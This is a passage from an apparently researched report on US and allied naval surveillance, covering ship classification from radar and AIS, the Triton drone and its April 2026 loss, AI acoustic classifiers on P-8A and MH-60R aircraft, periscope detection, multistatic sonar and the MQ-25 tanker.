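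Software then estimates the ship's length and the positions of its masts and superstructure, and compares them with known types. The length estimate depends on the ship's heading, because the radar measures only the ship's extent along the line of sight. For example, a 180 m ship at 50 degrees to the line of sight has a measured extent of about 116 m. If the software estimates the angle as 60 degrees, it will calculate a length of about 231 m and could mistake a medium-sized cargo ship for a large tanker.

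A camera gives a more recognisable picture, showing deck cranes, a gun or a hull number. But it views only a small part of the sea at a time, cloud can block it, and fine detail disappears with distance. Unlike the Global Hawk, the Triton can descend for a closer look. According to Defense One, the Navy plans to deliver the first two units of a better camera with a wide-area search mode in fiscal 2028.

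Radio receivers also detect the ship's emissions, which are as hard to match to the right track as an aircraft's. The receivers can distinguish a warship's air-search radar from a merchant ship's navigation radar, but they are less useful for telling merchant ships apart, since thousands carry the same commercial models.

The remaining source is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which a ship broadcasts its name, identity number, type, dimensions, position and course by radio. International rules require it on most larger merchant ships making international voyages. It is the only one of these sources that gives a name directly, but the ship supplies this information itself. Crews can switch the transmitter off or enter false details, and interference with satellite navigation can shift a ship's reported position by many miles even when its crew is honest.

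Tests of the Triton show little about how often it classifies ships correctly. In an assessment from November 2015 to January 2016, its maximum ranges for detecting and classifying ships exceeded the Navy's requirements, according to DOT&E's *MQ-4C*. Those ranges do not show how often the system mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat. By fiscal 2025 the Navy had fielded five newer versions of the software without operational testing, and DOT&E said any effects on the aircraft's imagery and tracking performance were unknown.

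### When the sources disagree

For most merchant ships, the radar image, emissions and broadcast are consistent. Contacts are harder to classify when these conflict, and each kind of conflict has innocent explanations as well as suspicious ones.

| Conflict | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar contact, no AIS | A small boat that needs no transmitter, a friendly warship, or a missed message | A ship hiding its identity | Camera; list of friendly ships |
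| AIS position, no radar contact | Navigation interference or an old report | Someone has invented a ship or falsified its position | A fresh radar sweep; the ship's earlier positions |
| AIS gives 90 m, radar image gives 180 m | A typing error, or a wrong heading in the length calculation | A ship using another's identity | A second image from a different angle |
| AIS says fishing vessel, receiver picks up a military radar | The software matched the signal to the wrong ship | A disguised military or intelligence vessel | A second bearing from another position; camera |

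Software could settle such conflicts by giving each source a weight and reporting the most probable type. But that can hide the disagreement between sources, which may be the most useful fact for an operator. A vessel that is 80 percent likely to be a fishing boat deserves a different response if all the sources are slightly vague than if three agree and one flatly contradicts them. A display that lists the conflicting evidence, like the prototype built after the Vincennes shootdown, would let the operator see the difference.

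A classifier's label can also mislead when it agrees with a ship's AIS broadcast. Developers often label training images by matching ships to AIS broadcasts, because nobody could photograph and label enough vessels by hand. The classifier therefore trains least on ships that do not broadcast, including many that a strike group most wants to find. If the software also uses AIS when it classifies a contact, a false broadcast may bias it towards the false type, and the operator may take the match between label and broadcast as confirmation.

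### Ten ships in a thousand

Guerre told Defense One that Triton operators register thousands of contacts, and that clicking on each one to identify it visually is "very labor intensive". At one minute each, identifying 1,000 contacts would take almost 17 hours. He hopes for software that lets an operator enter a length and breadth and get back "the 10 out of the 1,000" that fit.

Whether the list would contain only those ten depends on how often the software is wrong about the other 990. Suppose that it is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of ship. On average:

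- It flags 9.5 of the 10 ships of interest and misses half a ship.
- It wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 others, or 49.5 ships.
- It flags 59 ships in all, of which 9.5 ÷ 59, or about 16 percent, are of interest.

So about five out of six of the roughly 59 ships on the crew's list are false alarms, even though the software is working properly. Ordinary ships outnumber the other ten by 99 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the ten. The headline figure of 95 percent does not show this. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 99 percent of the ships, but it would be useless because it would miss all ten.

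At one minute per ship, the filter still cuts checking time from 17 hours to about one, because the crew checks only the 59 flagged ships. An unflagged ship has only about one chance in 1,900 of being of interest, so the crew can reasonably leave most of those alone. But if the software's misses are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that it missed at least one of the ten ships of interest. A crew that expects a particular ship should therefore look for it by other means rather than assume it will be flagged.

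Developers can lower the threshold so that the software catches more of the ships of interest, but it will then flag more of the others too. If it catches 99 percent of the ships of interest and flags 15 percent of the others, the list grows to about 158 ships. To make half the flags real while still catching 95 percent, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 1 percent. The share of flags that are real also depends on the traffic. If 100 of the 1,000 ships were of interest, about 68 percent of the flags would be real at the original settings, so a crew that moves from a hostile naval base to a busy strait should trust the same flag less.

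A second, independent check is more effective than re-examining the same evidence. If the Triton's operators examine all 59 ships with the camera and are also right 95 percent of the time, about 11 or 12 remain, of which nine are real. However, the expected number of misses rises from half a ship to about one. Repeating the radar classification may remove far fewer false alarms, since a cargo ship that resembles a naval supply vessel on one sweep will probably resemble it on the next.

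This second check makes the list short enough for a Poseidon to cover. A route past 59 ships scattered over 240,000 square nautical miles is very roughly 3,000 nautical miles long. Flying it at 440 knots takes nearly seven hours, but a Poseidon far from its base has only four hours on station. A route past 12 ships takes about three and a half hours, not counting time spent circling them. Experiments have directly studied a separate problem, which is how people behave when most of the alarms they check are false.

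### Tasking a Triton from a Poseidon

At present, a Poseidon crew that wants a Triton to look at something has to go through a ground center that may be thousands of miles away. On 5 August 2026, the makers of the two aircraft announced that they had demonstrated a shorter path. According to Boeing (2026), a P-8A operator sent a task to a simulated Triton and directed it to a specific area. The simulated drone planned and flew its own transit, used its sensors as the task required, processed the findings on board and reported back.

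The messages used the Universal Command and Control Interface, a standard format that lets machines from different manufacturers exchange tasks and results. AI algorithms collected, processed and shared the data on the Triton's side, according to a Northrop Grumman release carried in Seapower's *Tech Demo Proves Out MQ-4C Triton and P-8 Poseidon Enhanced Interoperability* (2026).

Both companies paid for the work, which took place in a laboratory with no aircraft flying. It showed that the two systems could exchange a task and a result over a standard connection. The companies' announcements give no error rates or measurements of time saved. A simulated sea also leaves out much of what makes classification hard, such as bad weather, false broadcasts and ships that resemble one another. Boeing told The War Zone that the next steps would depend on customers' requirements, and no flight test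 had a date.

Australia flies both aircraft. Kuper (2026), in *Poseidon and Triton demonstrate interoperability and connectivity*, wrote that the approach greatly reduces operators' workload and speeds up decisions. Both benefits are reasonable to hope for, but the demonstration produced no published evidence of either.

Direct tasking could save useful time, particularly against fast boats. Suppose a Poseidon crew glimpses a boat that can make 30 knots, and a request through the ground center takes 20 minutes to turn the drone's sensors towards it. The boat could by then be anywhere within ten nautical miles, an area of about 314 square nautical miles. If direct tasking took two minutes, the area would be about three square nautical miles, a hundredth of the size, because the search area grows with the square of the delay.

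Removing the ground center from the exchange also removes the people who might question a request. A Triton that turns away to help one Poseidon stops covering the area another commander asked for, and the Poseidon crew may not know about that task. Someone would still have to set priorities, either by writing rules into the software in advance or by keeping the power to overrule a request. The Poseidon crew would also have to judge the Triton's findings in the middle of another mission, work that two payload operators and an intelligence center do now.

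Onboard processing makes this more important. A drone that sends conclusions instead of full imagery needs less satellite capacity and can report sooner. But if the crew receives only a position and the label "patrol boat", they cannot tell whether the label came from a sharp image or a blurred one. Sending a small picture and the conflicting evidence with each label would use some of the saved capacity but let the crew check it.

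Direct tasking would remove a stop on the ground, but the crew would still depend on a satellite link that could fail. The demonstration routed data through a simulated satellite relay because two aircraft a thousand miles apart are beyond each other's horizon.

### The Triton lost on 9 April 2026

On 9 April 2026, shortly after a ceasefire between the United States and Iran began, a Triton crashed after patrolling the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz and starting back to Sigonella. Before it disappeared from public flight-tracking sites, its transponder sent code 7400, for a lost connection with the operators, and then 7700, for a general emergency. It descended from 52,000 ft to 9,500 ft in just under 15 minutes and last seemed to be heading towards Iran, according to The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026).

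Ynetnews (2026), relaying CNN's analysis of the flight data, put the interval between the codes at about 70 minutes. If that is right, and the first code reflected a real loss of contact, the drone stayed in the air for more than an hour afterwards, so the lost link alone would not fully explain the crash. One fault might have disabled the radio first and the aircraft later, or two separate things might have gone wrong. The descent averaged about 2,800 ft a minute, closer to an airliner's fast descent than to a fall, which suggests that the aircraft did not break up at high altitude.

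The Aviationist considered damage, a malfunction and jamming, and noted that a drone that only loses its link should follow a programmed procedure. It described that procedure using a different drone, the RQ-170, which was thought to circle until it regained contact or ran out of fuel. The comparison is loose because the Global Hawk family can fly a stored route and land automatically.

Trevithick (2026) reported in *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* that the Navy had confirmed the loss on 14 April in a one-line entry in its list of mishaps. He found no sign of hostile fire. The military normally counts losses to enemy action separately from mishaps, which also suggests an accident, but Breaking Defense's *Navy MQ-4C Triton suffers Class A mishap* treated both an accident and hostile fire as possible. The Navy does not appear to have published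 a cause by early October 2026.

If a group depends on the drone, its surveillance picture starts to become outdated when the link fails, even if the aircraft survives. After 70 minutes without an update, a ship making 15 knots may be more than 17 nautical miles from its last reported position, and the operators cannot move the camera to find it again. The group can send a Hawkeye, a helicopter or a fighter, taking it off its current task, or ask for a Poseidon.

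Replacing a Triton is harder. The Navy had received 20 by March 2025, and Defense One later counted 25 in operation. The Navy originally planned to buy 68 but has cut that to 27. Each costs about $238 million, according to Trevithick, and Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon requested no more Tritons in its fiscal 2027 budget proposal.

Long transits limit how many patrols a fleet of 20 Tritons can support. Sigonella is about 2,200 nautical miles from the Strait of Hormuz in a straight line, or more than seven hours each way at 300 knots, so a 24-hour flight leaves a little over nine hours at the strait. Keeping one Triton there at all times takes between two and three flights a day, and about five aircraft if each needs a day on the ground between flights. Losing one of those five would cut the patrol's aircraft by a fifth, though it would be only 5 percent of the fleet. These figures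 also assume that the drones are ready on schedule, but DOT&E judged the version it could assess unlikely to be reliable and available enough for the planned pace of operations.

A crash can also ground the rest of the fleet. After a Triton crashed in California in September 2018, the Navy stopped all Triton flight tests until it had finished investigating, according to USNI News' *Navy Stand-Down of Triton Drones Will Continue Until Crash Investigation Concludes* (2018). There may have been a similar pause after the 2026 crash, since flight trackers saw no Triton over the Persian Gulf from that day until 14 April. On 27 April another Triton was damaged in flight but landed safely, according to TSN's *США могли за загадкових обставин втратити вже два стратегічні розвідники*, a Ukrainian report. Japan has even fewer of the related Global Hawks to spare. It lost a third of its fleet in a single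 crash in September 2026, Arthur (2026) reported in *Japanese Global Hawk drone splashes down in crash*.

The Navy also retired the EP-3E, a crewed aircraft that collected radio signals, in November 2024, before operational tests had shown that the Triton could do the same work. DoD OIG warned of a possible gap in signals intelligence. Navy officials replied that the Triton was already useful to the fleet, that waiting for full test results can delay new equipment, and that software due in September 2025 would correct the remaining faults. The Triton had still not begun its full operational test when DOT&E reported on fiscal 2025, so nobody had independently established how well it collects the emissions that help to tell a warship from a merchant ship.

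## Software that classifies underwater sounds and periscopes

A submerged submarine doesn't broadcast its identity and radar can't detect it, so aircraft search for it mainly by sound. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second and can carry for many miles, but noise from merchant ships, rain, waves and whales often drowns out a modern submarine. Acoustic software may have to find one faint contact that nobody has noticed, whereas the software that sorts surface ships starts with thousands of contacts that radar has already found.

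### From the buoy to the display

A sonobuoy is an expendable tube about 90 cm long. After an aircraft drops it, the buoy lowers an underwater microphone on a cable to a chosen depth, while a float at the surface transmits the sound to the aircraft by radio. Crews drop buoys in patterns because each one covers only a small area. Depth matters because layers of warmer and colder water bend sound, so a microphone above such a layer may miss a submarine below it. Passive buoys only listen, while active buoys send out pulses of sound and pick up the echoes. The echoes can reveal a quiet submarine, but the pulses can also warn it that someone is searching.

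The usual display for passive buoys plots frequency across the screen and time down it. Random noise looks like speckle. A machine running at a steady speed keeps producing sound at the same frequency, which appears as a line. For example, a seven-bladed propeller that turns once a second produces a line at 7 Hz. Operators look for these lines and check their spacing and how they change. Lines at whole-number multiples of one frequency probably come from the same machine, and a set of machines can indicate the class of vessel.

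The processor needs about ten seconds of sound to separate two lines 0.1 Hz apart, because the finest difference it can resolve is roughly one divided by the listening time. Listening longer also makes a faint, steady line stand out from the noise, but it smears the line of a vessel that is changing speed.

Motion shifts the lines as well:

change in frequency ≈ frequency × speed towards the buoy ÷ speed of sound

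A 300 Hz tone from a submarine moving at 10 knots, or about 5 metres a second, arrives roughly 1 Hz too high as the submarine approaches and 1 Hz too low after it has passed. The operator can tell from the drop when the submarine was closest, and a sharper drop means it passed nearer.

Software can *detect* a line by comparing the energy at each frequency with the energy at neighbouring ones. It can *classify* the source by comparing the pattern of lines with recordings of known vessels, and *locate* it by crossing the bearings from two or more directional buoys. A bearing error of five degrees moves the estimated position by about 0.4 nautical miles at a range of five nautical miles. If two vessels are nearby and the software crosses a bearing to one with a bearing to the other, it will place a contact where there is no vessel.

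An operator can catch a wrong classification by checking the frequency lines it was based on, but a missed detection is harder to catch if the crew looks only at the buoys the software flags.

The main argument for the software is a shortage of trained sensor operators. UK Defence Journal notes that operators take years to train and that the volume of data has grown faster than the number of people who can read it.

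### The AUKUS software on the P-8A

Australia, Britain and the United States all fly the P-8A, and they share military technology under the AUKUS security pact. They developed joint acoustic software partly because they wanted to use one another's sonobuoys. In 2024 the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that a "trilateral algorithm" would let each country process data from the others' sonobuoys, according to Breaking Defense's *P-8 'trilateral algorithm' to hit field this year*. Even close allies guard such data, because it reveals where a country is listening, what it can detect and which submarines it is following.

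Britain's defense laboratory, Dstl (2023), announced that British algorithms had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft for the first time. In March 2025 the partners tested newer versions against each other at Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. That July the software flew on an Australian P-8A during Talisman Sabre, a large multinational exercise in Australia.

Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who leads responsible AI work at an Australian military innovation unit, called the software "a helper, not a decider" in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). She said the P-8A's operators "are always in control". In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, people still select the response, but the software supplies part of the analysis behind it.

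Captain Adam Allica, the project's Australian military lead, said the models let crews find and identify adversaries "more quickly than human operators could alone". The Australian Department of Defence repeats the claim in its summary of AUKUS work. Neither statement includes figures for the time saved, the number of submarines found or the rate of false alarms.

A claim about speed is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If an operator reports a possible submarine after a line has stayed steady for ten minutes, and the software raises an alert after two, the software may be better at recognising the pattern, or its designers may have set it to need less evidence. A fair test would compare the times at the same number of false alarms per hour. The partners may have run such a test and kept the results secret, which would be normal for submarine detection, but the public claim remains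 unsupported.

Britain had apparently not flown the software on its own P-8As by June 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, mentioned algorithms developed for the three countries' aircraft. When a member then asked whether AI had been deployed on the Royal Air Force's P-8As, the defense minister replied in *Boeing P-8* (Pollard, 2026) that the algorithms "are planned to be flown on our P8 aircraft in the future". He said Britain was meanwhile learning from its partners' use of them.

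### SensorMAX on the strike group's own helicopters

Unlike the P-8A, MH-60R helicopters fly from the strike group's own ships. In summer 2026, two of them carried an acoustic classifier called SensorMAX at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise held around Hawaii every two years. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes SensorMAX, reports that the crews flew a series of missions against an undersea threat and could manage up to eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as with existing equipment.

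The MH-60R has two pilots and one sensor operator, who monitors the sonobuoys as well as a radar, an infrared camera, a dipping sonar and electronic receivers. If the operator divided each minute equally among the buoys, going from four buoys to eight would cut the time for each from 15 seconds to 7.5. More buoys let the helicopter cover more water, but the operator has to rely more on the software to point to the right one.

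Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* describes compact classifiers built on a larger Lockheed model designed to interpret signals from many kinds of sensor. In such systems, the large model usually turns a sound into a list of numbers that describe its features, and the small classifier learns to match these lists to labels. Retraining only the small classifier takes little time and produces a small file. If SensorMAX works this way, that would explain how operators could retrain it in under five minutes and send the update to a helicopter in flight.

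The only performance figure comes from Richard Whitfield, a company engineer. He told Fabey in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise* that the system cut seven and a half minutes from the initial detection phase in an earlier trial against a standard training target. Lockheed had expected to save about five minutes. A submarine making eight knots travels one nautical mile in seven and a half minutes, so the faster detection could spare a crew from searching about three extra square nautical miles.

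Whitfield did not say how long the phase normally takes, how many runs the figure covers or how many false alarms there were. Training targets often emit preset sounds, which are easier to recognise than those of a submarine trying to stay quiet. Lockheed claimed that detection at RIMPAC was faster and more effective than with traditional methods, but published no comparison. Whitfield considers the system ready for real operations. The Navy would not discuss its immediate plans.

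### Retraining during a mission

A fixed classifier can go out of date, which is the argument for retraining it in flight. A submarine sounds different when it changes speed or a pump wears, and the water between the submarine and the buoy also alters the sound. A new class of submarine may not match anything in the software's library. Under the usual process, a crew might wait months for an update.

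In Lockheed's account, the helicopter sends acoustic data to a ground station. Operators there label the new sound, retrain the model and send a small update back over an encrypted link. They can replay a recording and consult a colleague, which the helicopter's only sensor operator has little time to do. A strike group far from land would need to put these operators aboard a ship or reach them by satellite.

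Labellers can replay a recording and still not know what made the sound. At an exercise, the organisers know where the submarine was and can confirm the label afterwards. In a real search, nobody may ever see the vessel, in which case the label is an expert's judgement but is used in retraining as if it were fact. The consequences of a wrong label depend on whether it marks a submarine as something else or something else as a submarine.

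| Mistake | Effect after the update | What the crew would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a fishing boat's generator as a submarine | Alerts on other boats with similar generators | Repeated false alarms, which the crew can investigate |
| Labelling a submarine as a merchant ship | The software ranks later contacts with it as harmless | Possibly nothing |
| Labelling a recording that contains two vessels | The classifier may attach the label to the louder one | Alerts that seem inconsistent |
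| Labelling correctly, but from one short recording | The classifier may miss the submarine at another speed or depth | Possibly nothing |

An update can also spread one person's mistake to every aircraft that receives it. If a second helicopter's software then reports the same submarine, the two reports are no more independent than those of two ships sharing CEC tracks. An echo from the helicopter's dipping sonar or a periscope sighting would be better confirmation.

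Lockheed lists four steps: capture, label, retrain and deploy. Its public description doesn't mention testing the updated model or requiring anyone to approve it. The company may have a check it didn't describe, but five minutes limits what any check could cover.

Testing whether an update has harmed the model's existing performance is the easier part. Training a classifier on a new sound can make it worse at recognising old ones, so testers would want to run stored recordings through the updated version. Suppose the software judges each buoy's sound in ten-second stretches. With eight buoys it makes 2,880 judgements an hour, and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would give about three false alarms an hour. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than that, testers would need about 3,000 varied stretches without a false alarm, or a little over eight hours of sound. A computer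 could probably process that much in a few minutes.

Testing the new label is much harder. Testers would need 59 independent recordings of the new submarine, with no misses, to be 95 percent confident that the updated model misses it less than 5 percent of the time. They may have only one recording. If they cut it into 59 pieces, all the pieces would share the same buoy, water and background noise, so the model could do well by learning the background instead of the submarine's sound.

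Frequent updates also make it harder for a crew to judge how much to trust the software. An operator learns over many flights which alerts deserve attention, but a mid-flight update may make some of that experience outdated. Two helicopters could also label the same sound differently because only one has received the update. Each crew would need to see which version it was using and be able to go back to the previous one.

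A sensible compromise would be to let a mission update add alerts but not remove them. A wrong label would then waste the crew's time but would not hide a submarine, and specialists could decide after the flight whether to make the change permanent. The drawback is that an operator who already has eight buoys to follow would get more alerts.

### Automatic periscope detection

DOT&E has tested an older kind of automatic recognition on the MH-60R. Submarines sometimes raise a periscope to look around, a mast to communicate or, if they have diesel engines, a tube to take in air. An aircraft's radar can detect these objects, but they are small and may be exposed for only a few seconds.

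*A Periscope Detection Radar* (Ousborne, Griffith and Yuan, 1997) explains why the Navy wanted to automate the search for periscopes. The radars it developed from the 1970s could detect masts in the open ocean if an alert operator noticed them on the screen. Near coasts, small boats, buoys and debris filled the screen and overwhelmed the operator. In fiscal 1993, the Navy began a programme called Automatic Radar Periscope Detection and Discrimination. The goal for aircraft was one false alarm per mission, and an alert on anything other than a periscope, such as a small boat, counted as false.

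The radar scans the same water 25 times in five seconds, and the software looks for an echo that recurs in enough of those scans, for example 13. An object moving at ten knots travels about 85 ft in that time, so the software tries a range of possible speeds to link the echoes.

Requiring an echo to repeat across scans removes nearly all random echoes. Suppose that chance produces a strong enough echo in 4 percent of scans, while a periscope produces one in 60 percent. The probability of at least 13 echoes in 25 scans is then about two in a trillion for chance and 85 percent for the periscope. But a breaking wave can return a strong echo for several seconds, so its echoes are not independent. When the engineers analysed recorded radar data, they found many orders of magnitude more of these false detections than the theory for random clutter predicted.

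The programme therefore added a second stage, in which software uses the length, movement and strength of each echo to distinguish masts from waves and boats. The software also tracks every persistent object, so that a boat the radar loses and finds again does not look like a newly raised periscope.

Testers flew the system between August 2012 and September 2013 off Massachusetts, Maryland and southern California. DOT&E judged it operationally effective and better than the radars on other submarine-hunting aircraft. In the calmer conditions common in the open ocean, where a carrier's escorts often work, it detected and classified periscopes at useful distances. In cluttered waters, "significant numbers of non-periscope detections" degraded its performance. DOT&E expected such conditions near coasts, the setting that had led the Navy to start the programme 20 years earlier.

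The public findings do not show whether the system met its goal of one false alarm per mission, because the detailed results are classified. NAVAIR's *NAWCWD team achieves automatic target recognition milestone* quotes the software team's leader calling it the team's first successful use of automatic target recognition on an aircraft. A year after the first assessment, DOT&E's *MH-60R Multi-Mission Helicopter* still recommended more testing in crowded coastal waters.

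A helicopter crew may have to fly to a periscope alert to find out that it is false. If the alert is ten nautical miles away and the helicopter flies at 120 knots, the trip takes five minutes, and the crew may have to leave its sonobuoys unmonitored if it flies out of their radio range.

### Multistatic sonar and the detections operators missed

The P-8A searches large areas mainly with Multistatic Active Coherent (MAC) sonar, in which some buoys send out pulses and others pick up the echoes. A submarine can tell where the pulses come from, but the receiving buoys are silent.

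The time an echo takes to arrive gives the total distance from the source to the submarine and on to the receiver. With the direction of the echo, this gives a position:

r = (L² − d²) ÷ 2(L − d cos θ)

Here r is the distance from the receiver to the submarine, L is the total path, d is the distance between the two buoys, and θ is the angle at the receiver between the directions of the source and the echo. Suppose the buoys are 5 km apart and an echo arrives ten seconds after the pulse, from a direction at a right angle to that of the source. The total path is then 15 km, and the submarine is about 6.7 km from the receiver.

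The seabed, wrecks and schools of fish also return echoes. If 16 receivers each register five of these after a pulse, the operators have 80 marks to check, and the next pulse adds more. The software displays possible submarines, but the crew has to decide which are real.

The Navy first tested MAC on the P-3C, the P-8A's predecessor. It paused the tests in May 2013 after poor results, which it said were probably caused by operator training and equipment faults, and resumed them that October. DOT&E concluded from the early data that operators recognised only a small fraction of the system's valid detections as targets. Real and false contacts looked different between environments, so crews could not learn a single reliable pattern. A year later, DOT&E reported that operators had also spent time assessing and pursuing false targets.

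DOT&E repeated this finding almost word for word after tests on the P-8A ended in February 2015. It may have just reused the earlier wording, but it also found that the sonar detected submarines about equally well from both aircraft. The office judged that MAC could search wide areas in some conditions but fell short of what the fleet said it needed to protect its most valuable ships.

These operators were overlooking correct detections, which is a different failure from accepting wrong ones. Leaving the decision to people does not prevent it. If the software detects 80 percent of submarines and operators recognise 20 percent of those detections, the crew finds only 16 percent:

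probability of finding the submarine = 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16

DOT&E found that the Navy's planning tool overestimated the chance of finding a submarine because it lacked a good estimate of how often operators would recognise a target. This matters when a carrier is waiting for aircraft to clear an area. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a submarine is there. After an unsuccessful search, a planner who believes that the crew finds 80 percent of submarines would put the chance that one is still there at about 17 percent. If the crew actually finds only 16 percent, the chance is about 46 percent.

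DOT&E made recommendations about the operators as much as the sonar. It called for tactics to help them turn the system's detections into confident ones, ways to balance their workload, and training on what real and false targets look like in different conditions.

The Navy later added decision aids to the P-8A. DOT&E's *Multistatic Active Coherent (MAC) System*, from fiscal 2020, reports that these aids improved operators' detection performance "in some environments". This is the most direct independent evidence that software helps acoustic operators, but the size of the improvement is classified. The Navy flew only 11 of the 32 planned test flights, so DOT&E also used data from fleet exercises and operations. DOT&E noted that an earlier round of tests had stalled because no submarine was available as a target.

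An enhanced version, MAC-E, is meant to search faster, reduce clutter and give operators a better display. Two P-8As flew four test sorties with it from Hawaii in July 2025, but *U.S. Navy Tests MAC-E Signal Processing System for P-8A Poseidon* (The Aviationist, 2025) gives no results. The Navy has since declared a wider P-8A upgrade with improved acoustics ready for initial use (The Aviationist, *The U.S. Navy Declares IOC for P-8A Poseidon Increment 3 Block 2*, 2026). DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2025 report that the spread of AI makes it "more critical than ever" to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. That report has no entry for the P-8A or the MH-60R.

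## Uncrewed aircraft and vessels that travel with the carrier

The strike group commander would control an uncrewed aircraft based on the carrier, so the group would not have to compete for it as it does for a Triton. The US Navy spent years trying to build one for surveillance. In 2011 the Pentagon approved requirements for a carrier drone for both surveillance and strikes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026). The drone was supposed to patrol up to 1,200 nautical miles from the ship, according to Trevithick's *Navy Wants 1,000 Mile Combat Radius For Carrier Based Tactical Drone Fleets* (2026). In 2016 the Navy changed the programme to develop a tanker instead, which became the MQ-25 Stingray.

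The Navy said it made the change because a tanker would free its fighters from refuelling one another. Trevithick still finds the change hard to explain. Giba and Forbes (2025), in *Strategic Acquisition Framework for Manned-Unmanned Teaming in Naval Aviation*, a student thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, blame changing requirements, which went from stealthy long-range strike in 2010 to surveillance in undefended airspace two years later. They argue that the Navy could build an aircraft once it had settled on one urgent job. Their argument is plausible, but choosing a tanker left the carrier without the surveillance drone the Navy had first asked for.

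### Controlling an MQ-25 from the ship

The people who fly the MQ-25 work in a room inside the carrier called the Unmanned Air Warfare Center. It contains the MD-5 control station, made up of consoles, network equipment and Lockheed Martin's MDCX software. The Congressional Research Service lists three versions: the MD-5C built into ships, the MD-5D ashore, and a mobile MD-5E for carriers without the full installation. The Navy installed the first test room aboard USS George H.W. Bush in August 2024. The one aboard USS Theodore Roosevelt became the first ready for deployment in March 2026, according to a Pentagon acquisition report quoted in The War Zone's *USS Theodore Roosevelt Is The First Carrier With A Drone Control Center*.

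Accounts of the MQ-25A's first flight differ over how much the pilots did. *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (DVIDS, 2026), a Navy release, states that Navy and Boeing pilots controlled the aircraft from an MD-5. Boeing (2026), the manufacturer, states that the aircraft autonomously taxied, took off, flew a preset plan and landed while the pilots sent commands and monitored it. The two accounts are compatible if "controlling" means giving instructions rather than moving the control surfaces. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, people select the action and software carries it out.

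The Navy calls these operators air vehicle pilots. In 2020 it created a warrant officer specialty for them, so that they could spend their careers on uncrewed aircraft rather than come from fighters or Hawkeyes for a single tour. Giba and Forbes list a training squadron, VUQ-10, and two planned operational squadrons, VUQ-11 and VUQ-12, all under the wing that also manages the Hawkeyes. Sharing a wing could help the two communities learn each other's work, though the air vehicle pilots will mainly refuel fighters.

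In October 2026, a control station aboard USS Ronald Reagan, at sea in the Pacific, controlled an MQ-25 more than 2,100 miles away through a network of low-orbit satellites. *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), a Navy release in Seapower, says the aircraft was at Boeing's plant in Illinois and does not mention a take-off. The trial therefore showed that commands from a moving carrier could reach the aircraft and take effect, but not that a crew at sea can fly a sortie that way, much less that the link would survive jamming.

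Landing is harder to control from a distance than cruising because the ship is moving. A carrier making 25 knots can be 25 nautical miles from its old position after an hour, so a drone that loses its link cannot rely on a stored route to get back. Usually, the ship broadcasts its position and motion over a short-range link, and the aircraft compares them with its own satellite navigation data. Boeing's next trials will cover precision landing and flight in the airspace around a carrier, according to Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*.

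Sailors on the carrier's deck normally direct pilots with hand signals. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard to follow them, so someone has to send it an electronic command for each turn and stop. The Navy tried a glove-like controller with the X-47B, an experimental drone that landed on a carrier in 2013, and a different handheld device with the MQ-25 demonstrator. The War Zone reported that it was still unclear which device the Navy would use in service.

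### What a tanker adds to surveillance

The Navy wants an MQ-25 to deliver at least 14,000 lb of fuel 500 nautical miles from the ship. If a fighter on patrol burns 6,000 lb an hour, an illustrative figure, that would keep one fighter airborne for about two hours and twenty minutes longer, or four fighters for 35 minutes longer each. The extra time could let a fighter sent to inspect an unknown contact wait for a second look.

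Refuelling takes up about a third of a carrier's F/A-18 force, according to The Maritime Executive's *One Step Forward, One Step Back for U.S. Navy's Next Carrier-Based Drone* (2026). On a carrier with 36 Super Hornets, freeing that third would raise the number available for other work from 24 to 36. The outlet does not explain how it counted, and The War Zone says only that tanking accounts for a significant portion of the jets' sorties. The actual gain will also depend on how many MQ-25s each carrier takes and how often they are fit to fly. The Navy expects to use the freed flights mainly for strike missions, so only some of them would go to surveillance.

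The Hawkeye could benefit more directly. Boeing's older demonstrator, the T1, has refuelled an E-2D and both types of carrier fighter, according to Báo Mới's *Boeing thử nghiệm UAV MQ-25A, giải phóng tiêm kích Mỹ*. A tanker that keeps a Hawkeye on station for another two hours adds two hours of radar coverage without carrying any sensors.

The documents agree less about the MQ-25's own surveillance role. The Department of Defense's *MQ-25 SAR DEC 2022* (2022), an acquisition report, includes surveillance in support of the strike group among the aircraft's roles. The War Zone expects a secondary surveillance capability from the start, whereas Giba and Forbes, like the Naval Air Forces handbook, treat it as a possible later addition. Few details of this role are public, and neither the Congressional Research Service nor The War Zone names a camera or radar.

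A capable radar aboard the tanker could detect ships well beyond the Hawkeye's horizon. At 25,000 ft, the line of sight to a ship's mast 50 ft high is about 200 nautical miles, so a tanker waiting 300 nautical miles from the carrier could detect ships up to 500 nautical miles from the carrier in that direction. But the tanker's position would depend on where fighters needed fuel, and any fuel it burned while watching would leave less for them. The carrier would also need people to interpret the radar images. Public descriptions of its control room mention pilots but no equivalent of the Triton's two payload operators.

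The Super Hornet that USS Gettysburg shot down in 2024 was working as a tanker. An MQ-25 in its place would have put no aviators at risk, but the cruiser would still have needed to recognise it as friendly, and it would have had no crew aboard to see the missile turn towards it. However, the drone's pilots aboard the carrier would have been able to see its position, and if the cruiser's watch had a direct line to their control room, it could have checked with them.

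### The MQ-25 in late 2026

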